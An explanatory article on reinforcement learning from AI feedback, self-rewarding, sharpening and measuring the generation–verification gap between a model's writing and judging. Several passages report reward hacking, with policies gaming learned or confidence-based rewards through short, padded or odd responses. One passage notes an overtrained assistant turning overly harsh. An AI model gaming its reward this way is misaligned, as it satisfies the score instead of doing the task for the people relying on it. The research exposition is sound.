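# The generation–verification gap and whether AI feedback can improve a model beyond its labeler's priors

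## What it means for a model to improve on its labeler's priors

Language models learn much of their final behavior from judgments about which of two answers is better. People made those judgments at first, but now another language model often does, and sometimes the model being trained judges its own answers. Training on a model's judgments is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). The model that judges is the *labeler*, and the knowledge, values, habits and errors it acquired in its own training are the *labeler's priors*. It is not obvious that a model trained on these judgments can improve on the labeler's priors, and the question is hard to settle because "better than the labeler's priors" can mean several things.

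### How labels become training

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Researchers treat the model as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and during this kind of training they call it the *policy*. Before this training, the policy has usually been through pretraining, which teaches it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate example answers.

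A *preference label* records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The label records only that choice, so we can't tell from it whether the user chose the answer for its correct name or its cautious tone.

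Developers train a *reward model* on many thousands of labels. It is usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number, the score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by two points, the higher-scoring response is preferred about 88% of the time. Once the scores fit the labels, reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score well.

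Pushed too far, this backfires. The reward model is reliable only on responses like those it learned from, and a policy can drift toward odd responses that score well without being good, a failure known as *reward hacking*. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, the *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The penalty also keeps responses varied, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out; without it the policy may collapse onto one high-scoring answer. The best policy under reward and penalty together has an exact form:

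$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference policy's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the score, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

Training reweights the responses the policy already gives. Suppose the reference policy answers a question about a popular misconception correctly 30% of the time and repeats the misconception the other 70%. If the correct answer scores two points higher and $\beta$ is 1, training multiplies its odds by about 7.4 and raises its share from 30% to 76%. Halving the penalty coefficient $\beta$ raises the share to 96%. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, whatever its score.

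Rafailov's team introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward as a ratio between the new policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. This ratio incorporates the KL penalty and lets the policy serve as its own reward model. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes for pairs that the implied reward ranks incorrectly.

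This method does not depend on who made the labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model can make them. The labeler receives instructions, a text, two candidate responses numbered 1 and 2, and a final line prompting it to choose the better one. The label is the pair of probabilities the model assigns to the tokens "1" and "2", such as 0.6 and 0.4. The researchers found that the order of the candidates could affect the label, especially with smaller labelers, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

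### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced RLAIF. The goal was to train an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why, without human labels for which answers were harmful. The team started with a model that had been trained on human feedback only to be helpful, and so would comply with many harmful requests. Human guidance about harm consisted of 16 short principles in plain English, called the *constitution*, and a handful of written examples.

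The procedure has two stages, beginning with critique and revision. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model is then given a stock instruction to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might break the law. When told to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. The team ran this cycle four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions along with ordinary helpful answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers, and for large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference.

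The other stage uses AI comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to a harmful prompt. A feedback model, typically a plain pretrained one, receives the conversation, one principle, and the two responses as options A and B. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." The feedback model's probabilities for A and B become the label. The labels are then used, as usual, to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

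This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The reward model also learned from 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, all made by people. People therefore supplied more than two-fifths of the preference data, as well as the data used to train the initial helpful model.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because the evaluators had instructions to prefer an engaged answer over an evasive one when both were equally harmless, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasiveness. The result is still good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for a single quality when people write the principles and provide the labels for everything else. It is weaker evidence about a model left entirely to its own judgment.

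Later systems have come closer to that. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the policy being trained scores its own responses against a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria. *Self-feedback* means any setup in which the labeler is the policy's starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) or a later version of it.

### The recycling objection and the reply

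The objection to this is that a labeler can express only what its training put there. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, asks why the model would write a harmful answer if it already knew the answer was harmful, and what its labels are worth if it did not know. Young also notes an apparent conflict with the data-processing inequality, an information theory theorem discussed in the next section. In lay terms, Astral Codex Ten's *Constitutional AI* (2023) compares the procedure to having the AI write an ethics textbook and then read it.

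There is solid evidence that judges inherit priors from the models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma base models, using the same preference data and settings. The reward models then scored single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models favored words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma-based ones favored words about love and relationships. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference shrank early and then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce it substantially, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after that many.

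Those reward models were at least influenced by outside data, which a labeler working from a prompt alone doesn't have. Coyne (2026) observes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that when a model decides whether a principle applies to a response, it interprets the principle's words using what it learned in pretraining. For example, an instruction to choose the less harmful response doesn't define harm, so the labeler relies on its pretraining to decide what counts as harmful.

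The objection is right about where labels come from, but it rests on the false assumption that whatever a model has learned already shows in what it writes. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. A model that imitates human text may well assert it that often, even if it can pick out the false answer when shown it beside the true one. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about ethics: GPT-4 could write a decent sermon against lying and still give false answers. In Young's terms, knowing and doing are decoupled, and a label can carry knowledge that the model does not use in ordinary generation.

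The more general reply is that recognizing a good answer can be easier than producing one. This is often true for people, which is one reason developers collect comparisons instead of asking annotators to write ideal answers. Swamy (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proposes that for models too, on some problems, the rule for judging answers is much simpler than the skill of writing them. In that case, preference data can teach the rule fairly easily, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well by it. The *generation–verification gap* measures this advantage in practice as the increase in average quality from filtering or reweighting a model's responses by a verifier's scores.

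Whether a gap exists is an empirical question, and the answer for people may not hold for models. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which language models were often better at generating answers than at telling good ones from bad. It adds that comparing two answers can take a model more computation than writing one, because the model has to read both first. The reply therefore shows that self-feedback *can* work, but not that it will work for a particular model and task. That is why *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) proposed measuring the gaps between a model's abilities to generate, discriminate and critique.

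### Three things a policy might exceed

A claim that a policy has improved on its labeler's priors could mean that it exceeds any of the following:

- (a) its own starting behavior;
- (b) the quality of what the labeler itself writes;
- (c) the labeler's judgment of what is good.

The weakest standard for improvement is that the model does better than it did at the start of training. The policy in the misconception example met this standard by going from 30% to 76% correct, without learning any new facts. To improve at all, it needed only a labeler that preferred the correct answer to the false one more than half the time. Lee and colleagues report gains of this kind even when the labeler and the starting policy were the same checkpoint.

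In self-feedback, the labeler and the starting policy are the same model, so a policy that beats its starting behavior has generally also beaten what its labeler would have written to the same prompt. With a stronger labeler, a policy can improve on its starting behavior without beating the labeler's own writing, and people easily mistake the first for the second. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on GPT-3.5's answers and then trained them with DPO on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The feedback stage improved most of the models considerably, in some cases adding more than ten percentage points of win rate against a fixed opponent. But training the same base models to imitate GPT-4's answers, with no feedback stage, worked as well or better. When the labeler is stronger than the policy, this comparison is needed before crediting the feedback.

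The labeler's judgment is different because it is what training aims at. If the labeler in the misconception example shares the misconception and scores the false answer two points higher, the same formula cuts the probability of the correct answer from 30% to about 5%. The reward rises as it did before, and nothing inside the procedure distinguishes the good run from the bad one. Constitutional AI (Bai et al.) reports a mild real case in which an assistant trained for too long became overly harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. The policy learned this behavior because the reward model scored it well.

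A policy can still be more consistent than any single judgment from its labeler. Random errors tend to cancel when a reward model is fit to many labels, and averaging over both orders of presentation removes some of the position bias. Bai et al. likewise found that drawing on 16 principles gave a more robust reward model than using one throughout. Errors that always go in the same direction do not cancel, so correcting them requires something from outside the labeler, such as human labels or a program that checks the answer.

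Self-feedback can therefore reasonably aim at (a) and (b), but (c) is the target it trains toward, including any mistakes in that target. This matters for evaluation as much as for training. Sharma's team deliberately used the same model to label the training pairs and to grade the finished policies, so their win rates measure how well each policy satisfies that model's preferences. These win rates allow a fair comparison of training methods under one judge, but they can't reveal that judge's mistakes.

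## How self-feedback can help when no new information enters

When a model trains only on its own judgments, its labels contain no outside information. The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem from information theory, implies that this training cannot add to the information the model holds. The model can still get much better at using that information.

### The data-processing inequality

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the truth about some task, $D$ some data about it, and $Z$ anything a procedure computes from $D$ without another look at $X$. Then

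$$I(X;Z)\;\le\;I(X;D)$$

Processing data can't add information about what the data describe. Software can make a blurred photograph easier to read, but it can't recover a number plate that the blur has wiped out completely.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies this to self-training. If a model trains only on data written by its predecessor, it can hold no more information about the task than the predecessor did. Random sampling doesn't help, because randomness carries no information about the task. In practice, each round also loses some information because samples are finite and training is imperfect. The paper describes a judge model that had to infer from a conversation what a user wanted and decide whether a reply complied. With each round of training on its own earlier outputs, it accepted fewer of the same replies, until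 it rejected nearly all of them.

Li and colleagues conclude that synthetic data improves a model only when an external signal enters the loop. They count frozen judges and fixed written principles as external. But a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint contains only what that checkpoint already had, so by their formula it adds no information in the first round. At most, it can help later rounds recover information they have lost. Written principles do add information, because people wrote them.

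### Holding information and using it

Information and accuracy are different quantities. A student who gets every true-or-false question wrong provides as much information about the correct answers as one who gets them all right, since anyone who knew that every answer was wrong could reverse them.

The inequality also ignores how much computation it takes to use information. The printed numbers in a Sudoku determine its solution, so a solver has all the necessary information but still has to work out the answer. As Swamy notes, filling in a few more cells makes the puzzle easier even though those cells were already determined. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the problem to classical information theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of a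 game and a short learning algorithm, without any human games. Classical measures imply that it learned almost nothing. This account is compatible with the inequality. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) treats the inequality as a limit on the whole process, and within that limit more computation can make more of the fixed information accessible.

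AlphaZero is only a partial precedent for self-feedback. The rules determined who won each practice game, so its feedback was always right. A language model grading its own essay has no such rules to rely on, so its feedback can be wrong.

### Why scoring is easier than searching

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) built a theory of self-improvement based on how much computation is needed. They start from a *self-reward*, a score that a model can give to any response without outside help. Their simplest version is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole response. Scoring a finished response takes little computation because software runs the model over the text once and adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities.

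Finding the highest-scoring response is much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. The usual shortcut, *greedy decoding*, takes the most probable token at each step, but it can miss the most probable response. Suppose a model starts with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40%. After "Yes", it spreads its probability evenly over ten continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 6%. After "No", it gives one continuation a probability of 90%, so that complete response has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding starts with "Yes" and ends on a 6% response. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable response if that response has a probability above 50%, and that it can fail otherwise.

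They also prove that finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time as responses get longer. The proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. They construct a simple language model whose responses encode the possible divisions, with the best division as the most probable response. A fast way to find that response would therefore solve the network problem quickly too. Yet sampling from this model and scoring a given response are both fast.

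This result shows that a specially constructed model can give its top score to a response it has no practical way of finding, but it doesn't show that ordinary prompts are this hard. Training that makes such responses easy to produce adds no information and is consistent with the inequality.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues call this kind of training *sharpening*: it moves a model's probability toward the responses that the model itself scores highest. A fully sharpened model $\hat\pi$ answers each prompt $x$ with the response that maximizes the self-reward of the base model, the model as it stood before training:

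$$\hat\pi(x)\;\approx\;\arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x;\pi_{\text{base}})$$

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is a tilted version of the base model:

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the formula for reward and penalty from the previous section, with the self-reward replacing the reward learned from labels. If the self-reward is the log probability, tilting raises each probability to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Three responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become 66%, 24% and 11% at $\beta=1$, and at $\beta=0.25$ the first response has 92%.

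Huang and colleagues analyze two ways to train toward this target. One is supervised fine-tuning on best-of-N samples:

1. Collect a set of prompts.
2. Sample $N$ responses to each prompt from the base model.
3. Score every response with the self-reward and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt.
4. Fine-tune the model to imitate the responses it kept.

The developer runs the search once, during training, and the finished model should then give in one attempt the kind of answer that used to take $N$ attempts.

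The other is reinforcement learning on the self-reward, which they implement with a variant of DPO. It samples two responses, $y$ and $y'$, to each prompt and computes the difference between their self-rewards. It then adjusts the policy $\pi$ to bring the two sides of this expression as close together as possible:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)}\;\approx\;r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)-r_{\text{self}}(y'\mid x)$$

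Ordinary DPO trains only on which response won. This version also uses the difference in score, so a large difference produces a large shift in probability.

Either method can fail if the network can't represent the sharpened policy. Huang and colleagues construct a two-token example in which no setting of the parameters gives the top response more than half the probability. Selecting among samples at answer time would still work in that example.

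### Coverage

Best-of-N can only select from what the model produces, so it depends on *coverage*, the probability that the policy already gives to good responses. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, eight samples contain at least one good response only about 0.8% of the time, so even a perfect judge would rarely have one to select.

| Probability of a good response | Chance that 8 samples contain one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
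|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.6% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 2,995 |

Low coverage also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. Suppose a judge accepts every good response and 1% of bad ones. If 1 response in 1,000 is good, the judge accepts about ten bad responses for every good one, and a model fine-tuned on the accepted set learns mostly from errors. If 1 in 10 is good, it accepts about eleven good responses for every bad one.

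Huang and colleagues measure coverage for the response with the highest self-reward, which need not be a good one. Their coefficient is the average, over prompts, of one divided by that response's probability:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the top-scoring response always has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the coefficient is 1,000. In the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities provably needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Best-of-N fine-tuning comes close to that minimum. Developers can save samples by stopping early on prompts where a high-probability response has already appeared. With a fixed $N$, cutting the share of unsharpened prompts from 10% to 1% takes about 100 times as many samples, while early stopping reduces the factor to about 10.

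Reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid the dependence on coverage through *exploration*, which is encouraged by a bonus for trying responses that the current policy rarely gives. The number of samples needed then depends on how well the scores of responses already tried predict the scores of untried ones. For simple models described by $d$ numerical features, this number grows polynomially with $d$, while best-of-N fine-tuning can need exponentially many samples. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this case is stylized, since anyone who could read the model's parameters could compute the sharpened version directly. The result also requires a clear margin between the best response and the second-best. With a real labeler, exploration raises the risk of reward hacking because it favors unusual responses.

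### Best-of-50 in practice

Huang and colleagues tested sharpening on seven models, including Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and several of Microsoft's small Phi models. The six tasks covered school and competition mathematics, logical deduction, and college biology, physics and chemistry. For each question, they sampled 50 responses, kept the one the model assigned the highest probability, and compared its accuracy with that of greedy decoding.

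Best-of-50 beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Compared with greedy decoding, it improved every model on at least one task and every task for at least one model, but it made some combinations worse. Most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 samples. Accuracy sometimes fell as $N$ grew, either because the model was too weak at the task for its probabilities to be informative, or because the score favored short responses, which have fewer token probabilities to multiply, and so selected answers that skipped the reasoning. Dividing the score by length, or choosing the most common final answer, generally gave larger gains.

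Coverage was high: for most questions, at least one of the 50 samples was correct. On the multiple-choice and true-or-false tasks, this is weak evidence of the model's ability, because 50 random guesses would almost always include the right answer, even with four options.

The team then fine-tuned two models on their own best-of-50 responses. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% relative to greedy decoding on competition mathematics, 12% on logical deduction and 2% on school mathematics. Mistral-7B gained about 9% on competition mathematics, though results varied widely between runs. These numbers are favorable because the team chose combinations that had already done well at answer time and reported each run's best checkpoint. Even so, they show that training can capture part of the benefit of selection without outside labels.

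### When a judge is easier to learn than a writer

In the sharpening theory, the scoring rule is given, but a reward model has to learn its rule from data. Swamy and coauthors found a similar puzzle in this case. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it learned from, and sampling new responses adds no new preferences. The researchers prove that, under idealized conditions, training a policy directly on the labels produces the same policy as training it through a reward model.

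Experiments on summarization compared two ways to train a policy from the same preference pairs. The first ran DPO directly on the pairs. The second trained a reward model on them, used it to rank 25 new summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Both started from the same checkpoint and used the same optimizer, but the second method's win rate was higher by a roughly constant 10 to 12 points across different amounts of data.

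They explain this as the previous section does, by arguing that judging can be simpler to learn than writing. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. They also predicted that the gain would vanish on tasks where judging is as complex as writing. When they tested this with two-word summaries, the gain shrank to about one point at most. It disappeared when they scored summaries by word overlap with a reference text that the model didn't see. A model would have to know the reference to judge by that standard, and if it knew the reference, it could write it out.

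These experiments support the explanation well for summarization, but the labels came from people or GPT-4o, so they are evidence about getting more out of existing labels. For self-feedback, they suggest as a rule of thumb that a model's judgment is unlikely to add much when judging an answer requires already knowing it, as with recalling an obscure date.

### Repeating the process

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to repeated rounds, in which each new model scores its own responses by their log probabilities and trains on the result. Its measure of the starting model, $\kappa_0$, is the coverage coefficient above, which can be very large for long responses. For example, if the most probable 100-token response has a probability of 0.9 at each token, its total probability is about 1 in 38,000.

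Fu and colleagues count a single round as a failure on a prompt if the updated model gives its own top response no more than half of the probability. In the hardest cases, the failure rate is at least of the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $|\Pi|$ the number of models that training could produce. With a diffuse starting model and a modest budget, one round is therefore unreliable. They also bound $F_T$, the share of prompts on which the model still gives its top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less after $T$ rounds:

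$$F_T\;\lesssim\;\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt n},\qquad A=\frac{1}{\sqrt c},\qquad B_T=\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest margin between the top response and the runner-up, and $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence assigns to its top response on any prompt. The term $B_T$, which contains $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start.

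The formula supports a weaker claim. The sequence that defines $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. A diffuse starting model therefore makes $A$ large, at least as large as $B_T$, and $A$ doesn't shrink with more rounds. More samples per round reduce the bound, but it still depends on the starting model.

The guarantee also concerns confidence alone. A model that has become 99% sure of a popular misconception satisfies it perfectly.

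### When high self-reward is not high quality

Sharpening improves answers only if the responses a model scores highest are also the better ones. In the misconception example from the previous section, the model gave the correct answer 30% of the time. If its self-reward is log probability, sharpening at $\beta=1$ cuts that to about 16%, because the false answer is more probable. If the same model were prompted to compare the two answers, it might favor the correct one, and training on that score would then make the correct answer more common. Such judgments fit Huang and colleagues' definition of self-reward, but their experiments didn't include any.

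He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested how confidence-based rewards affect individual answers. They trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence in its own responses. In 22 cases the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training mainly increased the model's confidence in it. Of the other three, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. This kind of training therefore helps mostly by making answers more consistent, so that a model that was right more often than not becomes right nearly every time.

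Rewarding confidence can also lead to reward hacking. When He and colleagues rewarded the total probability of a response, the model drifted toward very short answers. When they rewarded low average uncertainty per token, it padded its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict. On a larger dataset, they rewarded agreement with the model's most common answer. This matched or beat training on the true answers at first, but later accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

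In another experiment, the team trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where its most confident answer was usually wrong. Its answers to two problems outside the training set still changed from wrong to right. These were the same two that had improved in the 25-problem experiment, so the team already had evidence that the model's confidence favored the correct answers on them. Training on one problem apparently increased the model's confidence on others, which helped where higher confidence already went with correctness. Before training with self-feedback, developers can check whether the two go together on a sample of prompts with known answers.

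## Measuring the gap before training

Before training, developers can check whether a model's judgments favor its better answers. They use those judgments to filter the model's responses to questions with known answers, then measure how much accuracy rises. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) formally defined this check in *Mind the Gap* and ran it on more than 20 models.

### The definition

Let $f$ be the policy and $g$ the judge, and let $J(f)$ be the average true quality of the policy's responses. On questions with one right answer, $J(f)$ is simply accuracy. The judge's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ becomes a weight $w_g(x,y)$, and the weights produce a new distribution over the same responses:

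$$f_g(y\mid x)\;\propto\;f(y\mid x)\,w_g(x,y)$$

The generation–verification gap is the difference in average quality between the two:

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

In self-feedback, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. The weights depend on the training method. For fine-tuning on filtered responses, the weight is 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the weight is $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, which makes $f_g$ the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty. The gap is therefore what one round of training would gain if the model learned the reweighted distribution perfectly. Real training gains at least the gap minus the quality the model loses by imitating that distribution imperfectly.

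A policy that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, however good its judge. Song and colleagues therefore also define a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement and then averages over prompts. If $q(x)$ is the average quality on prompt $x$ before reweighting, $q_g(x)$ the average after it, and $u_{\max}$ the highest possible quality, then

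$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{q_g(x)-q(x)}{u_{\max}-q(x)}\right]$$

A rise from 80% to 82% on a question is a gap of two points and a relative gap of 10%.

What the judge needs follows from a short calculation. On a single prompt, the gap equals

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(w_g,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w_g]}$$

where $u$ is true quality and both the covariance and the average run over the policy's own responses. The average weight is positive, so the sign of the gap depends only on whether higher weights tend to go with higher quality. If all the responses to a prompt are equally good or equally bad, the covariance is zero and no judge can help.

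The correlation also has to hold within each prompt. A judge might give high scores to every answer on easy questions and low scores to every answer on hard ones. Its scores would correlate with quality across the dataset, but they could not be used to improve the answer to any question.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a judge picks the better of two responses. Both are right 4% of the time and both are wrong 64% of the time, and in those cases the choice makes no difference. The other 32% are mixed pairs. If the judge picks the right answer from a mixed pair 70% of the time, the final accuracy is

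$$0.04+0.32\times0.70=0.264$$

Accuracy rises from 20% to 26.4%, a gap of 6.4 points and a relative gap of 8%.

| Judge's accuracy on mixed pairs | Accuracy of best-of-two | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | +16 |
| 70% | 26.4% | +6.4 |
| 50% | 20% | 0 |
| 40% | 16.8% | −3.2 |

For a policy with accuracy $p$ and a judge with accuracy $a$ on mixed pairs, the gap is $2p(1-p)(a-\tfrac12)$. For a given $p$, the gap is proportional to how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%, or chance.

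The common explanation for such gains, that the model is better at judging than at writing, compares two abilities that have no common scale. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, a coin flip picks the correct one half the time, but random typing almost never produces a correct answer. A judge can help even if its percentage is lower than the policy's. If the policy is right 90% of the time and the judge picks correctly from only 60% of such mixed pairs, best-of-two raises accuracy to 91.8%. The judge's scores only have to correlate with quality among the policy's own samples, so testing it on wrong answers from another source can mislead, because those may be easier to spot.

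### Judges that accept or reject

Many judges pass or fail each response separately. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a simple rule for this case. Accepting a response multiplies the odds that it is correct by a fixed ratio:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{share of right answers accepted}}{\text{share of wrong answers accepted}}$$

The rule assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. If the policy is right 20% of the time, the odds that an answer is right are 1 to 4. A judge that accepts 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones doubles those odds to 1 to 2, so 33% of accepted answers are right. A judge that accepts 90% of both leaves the odds unchanged. The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of a judge, because a useless judge that rejected every answer from this policy would still be correct 80% of the time.

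Drawing more samples until the judge accepts one makes an acceptance more likely but doesn't raise the 33%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that false acceptances reduce accuracy by at most the number of samples times the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers. With five samples and a 1% rate, the loss is at most five percentage points. With large numbers of samples, the judge's errors limit how high accuracy can go.

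*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how quickly a judge's errors reduce the gain from selecting among a model's responses. A small model gave 32 responses to each of 512 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and only 20.9% of the responses were right. Selecting responses with a program that checked the answers raised accuracy to 77.2%, the highest possible result because the remaining problems had no right response among the 32. Randomly flipping 10% of the program's verdicts cut accuracy to 53.1%, flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%, and flipping half cut it to 21.1%. Choosing the most common answer, with no judge, gave 45.5%, so a judge that was wrong 30% of the time did worse than a simple vote.

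If every question had the average accuracy of 20.9%, the odds rule would predict about 70% for the run with 10% of verdicts flipped. The real result was probably lower because the questions differed in difficulty, and a judge's errors do more harm where right answers are rare.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define a similar measure, *verifier gain*, as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. They tested it on 144 combinations of writer and judge, letting the writer try each problem up to ten times until the judge accepted an answer. The gain they calculated from one round of verdicts predicted the actual improvement well, so developers can compare judges without running the full procedure.

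When this measure is calculated over a whole dataset, however, a judge can score well just by accepting the answers to easy questions. Suppose a policy always answers the same half of the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly, and the judge accepts every answer in the first half and none in the second. Accuracy among accepted answers is 100%, an apparent gain of 50 points, but resampling can't improve the answer to any question. Calculating the gap one question at a time, as in Song and colleagues' definition, avoids this error.

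### Running the measurement

Song and colleagues measured the gap as follows:

1. Take a set of prompts with known answers.
2. Sample 128 responses to each prompt from the policy.
3. Have the judge score each response once.
4. Keep the responses that reach a threshold.
5. Subtract the accuracy of all the responses from the accuracy of those that remain.

They sampled with moderate randomness, since greedy decoding would give the same response every time and leave nothing to filter. They used base models, which have had only pretraining, because later training may already include a round of self-improvement. They scored each response only once to save computation. To test the effect of this choice, they had models judge the same responses 64 times each. The larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time on most responses, so repeated scoring would have added little for those models.

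### How the judge gives its verdict

The team compared several ways of asking the model to judge responses. In the multiple-choice format, the score is the probability the model gives to the word "Correct" as opposed to "Incorrect", without reasoning first. In the chain-of-thought formats, the model writes a justification of up to 50 words and then gives either a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In the tournament format, the model compares responses in pairs and the losers drop out, so one of every 32 responses remains after five rounds.

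The table gives the gap on GSM8K, in percentage points, for some of the models. B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The multiple-choice column shows the gap from keeping the top-scoring fifth of responses to each question, and the chain-of-thought column shows the gap from keeping responses that score at least 8.

| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Multiple choice | Chain-of-thought score | Tournament |
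|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | +7.4 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | +1.7 | +3.2 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | +4.8 | +2.5 | +6.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | +2.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | +4.9 | +3.4 | +5.7 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 71.7% | +6.8 | +2.7 | −0.4 |

Multiple choice produced some of the largest gains but also the largest losses, and neither the size nor the accuracy of the Qwen-1.5 14B model would have predicted its loss. Chain-of-thought scoring produced smaller gains but almost never did harm in medium-sized and large models, so it is the safer choice for a developer who can't measure the gap on the task at hand. Tournaments often did well, but each further round tended to add less because the remaining wrong answers were ones the judge had already favored.

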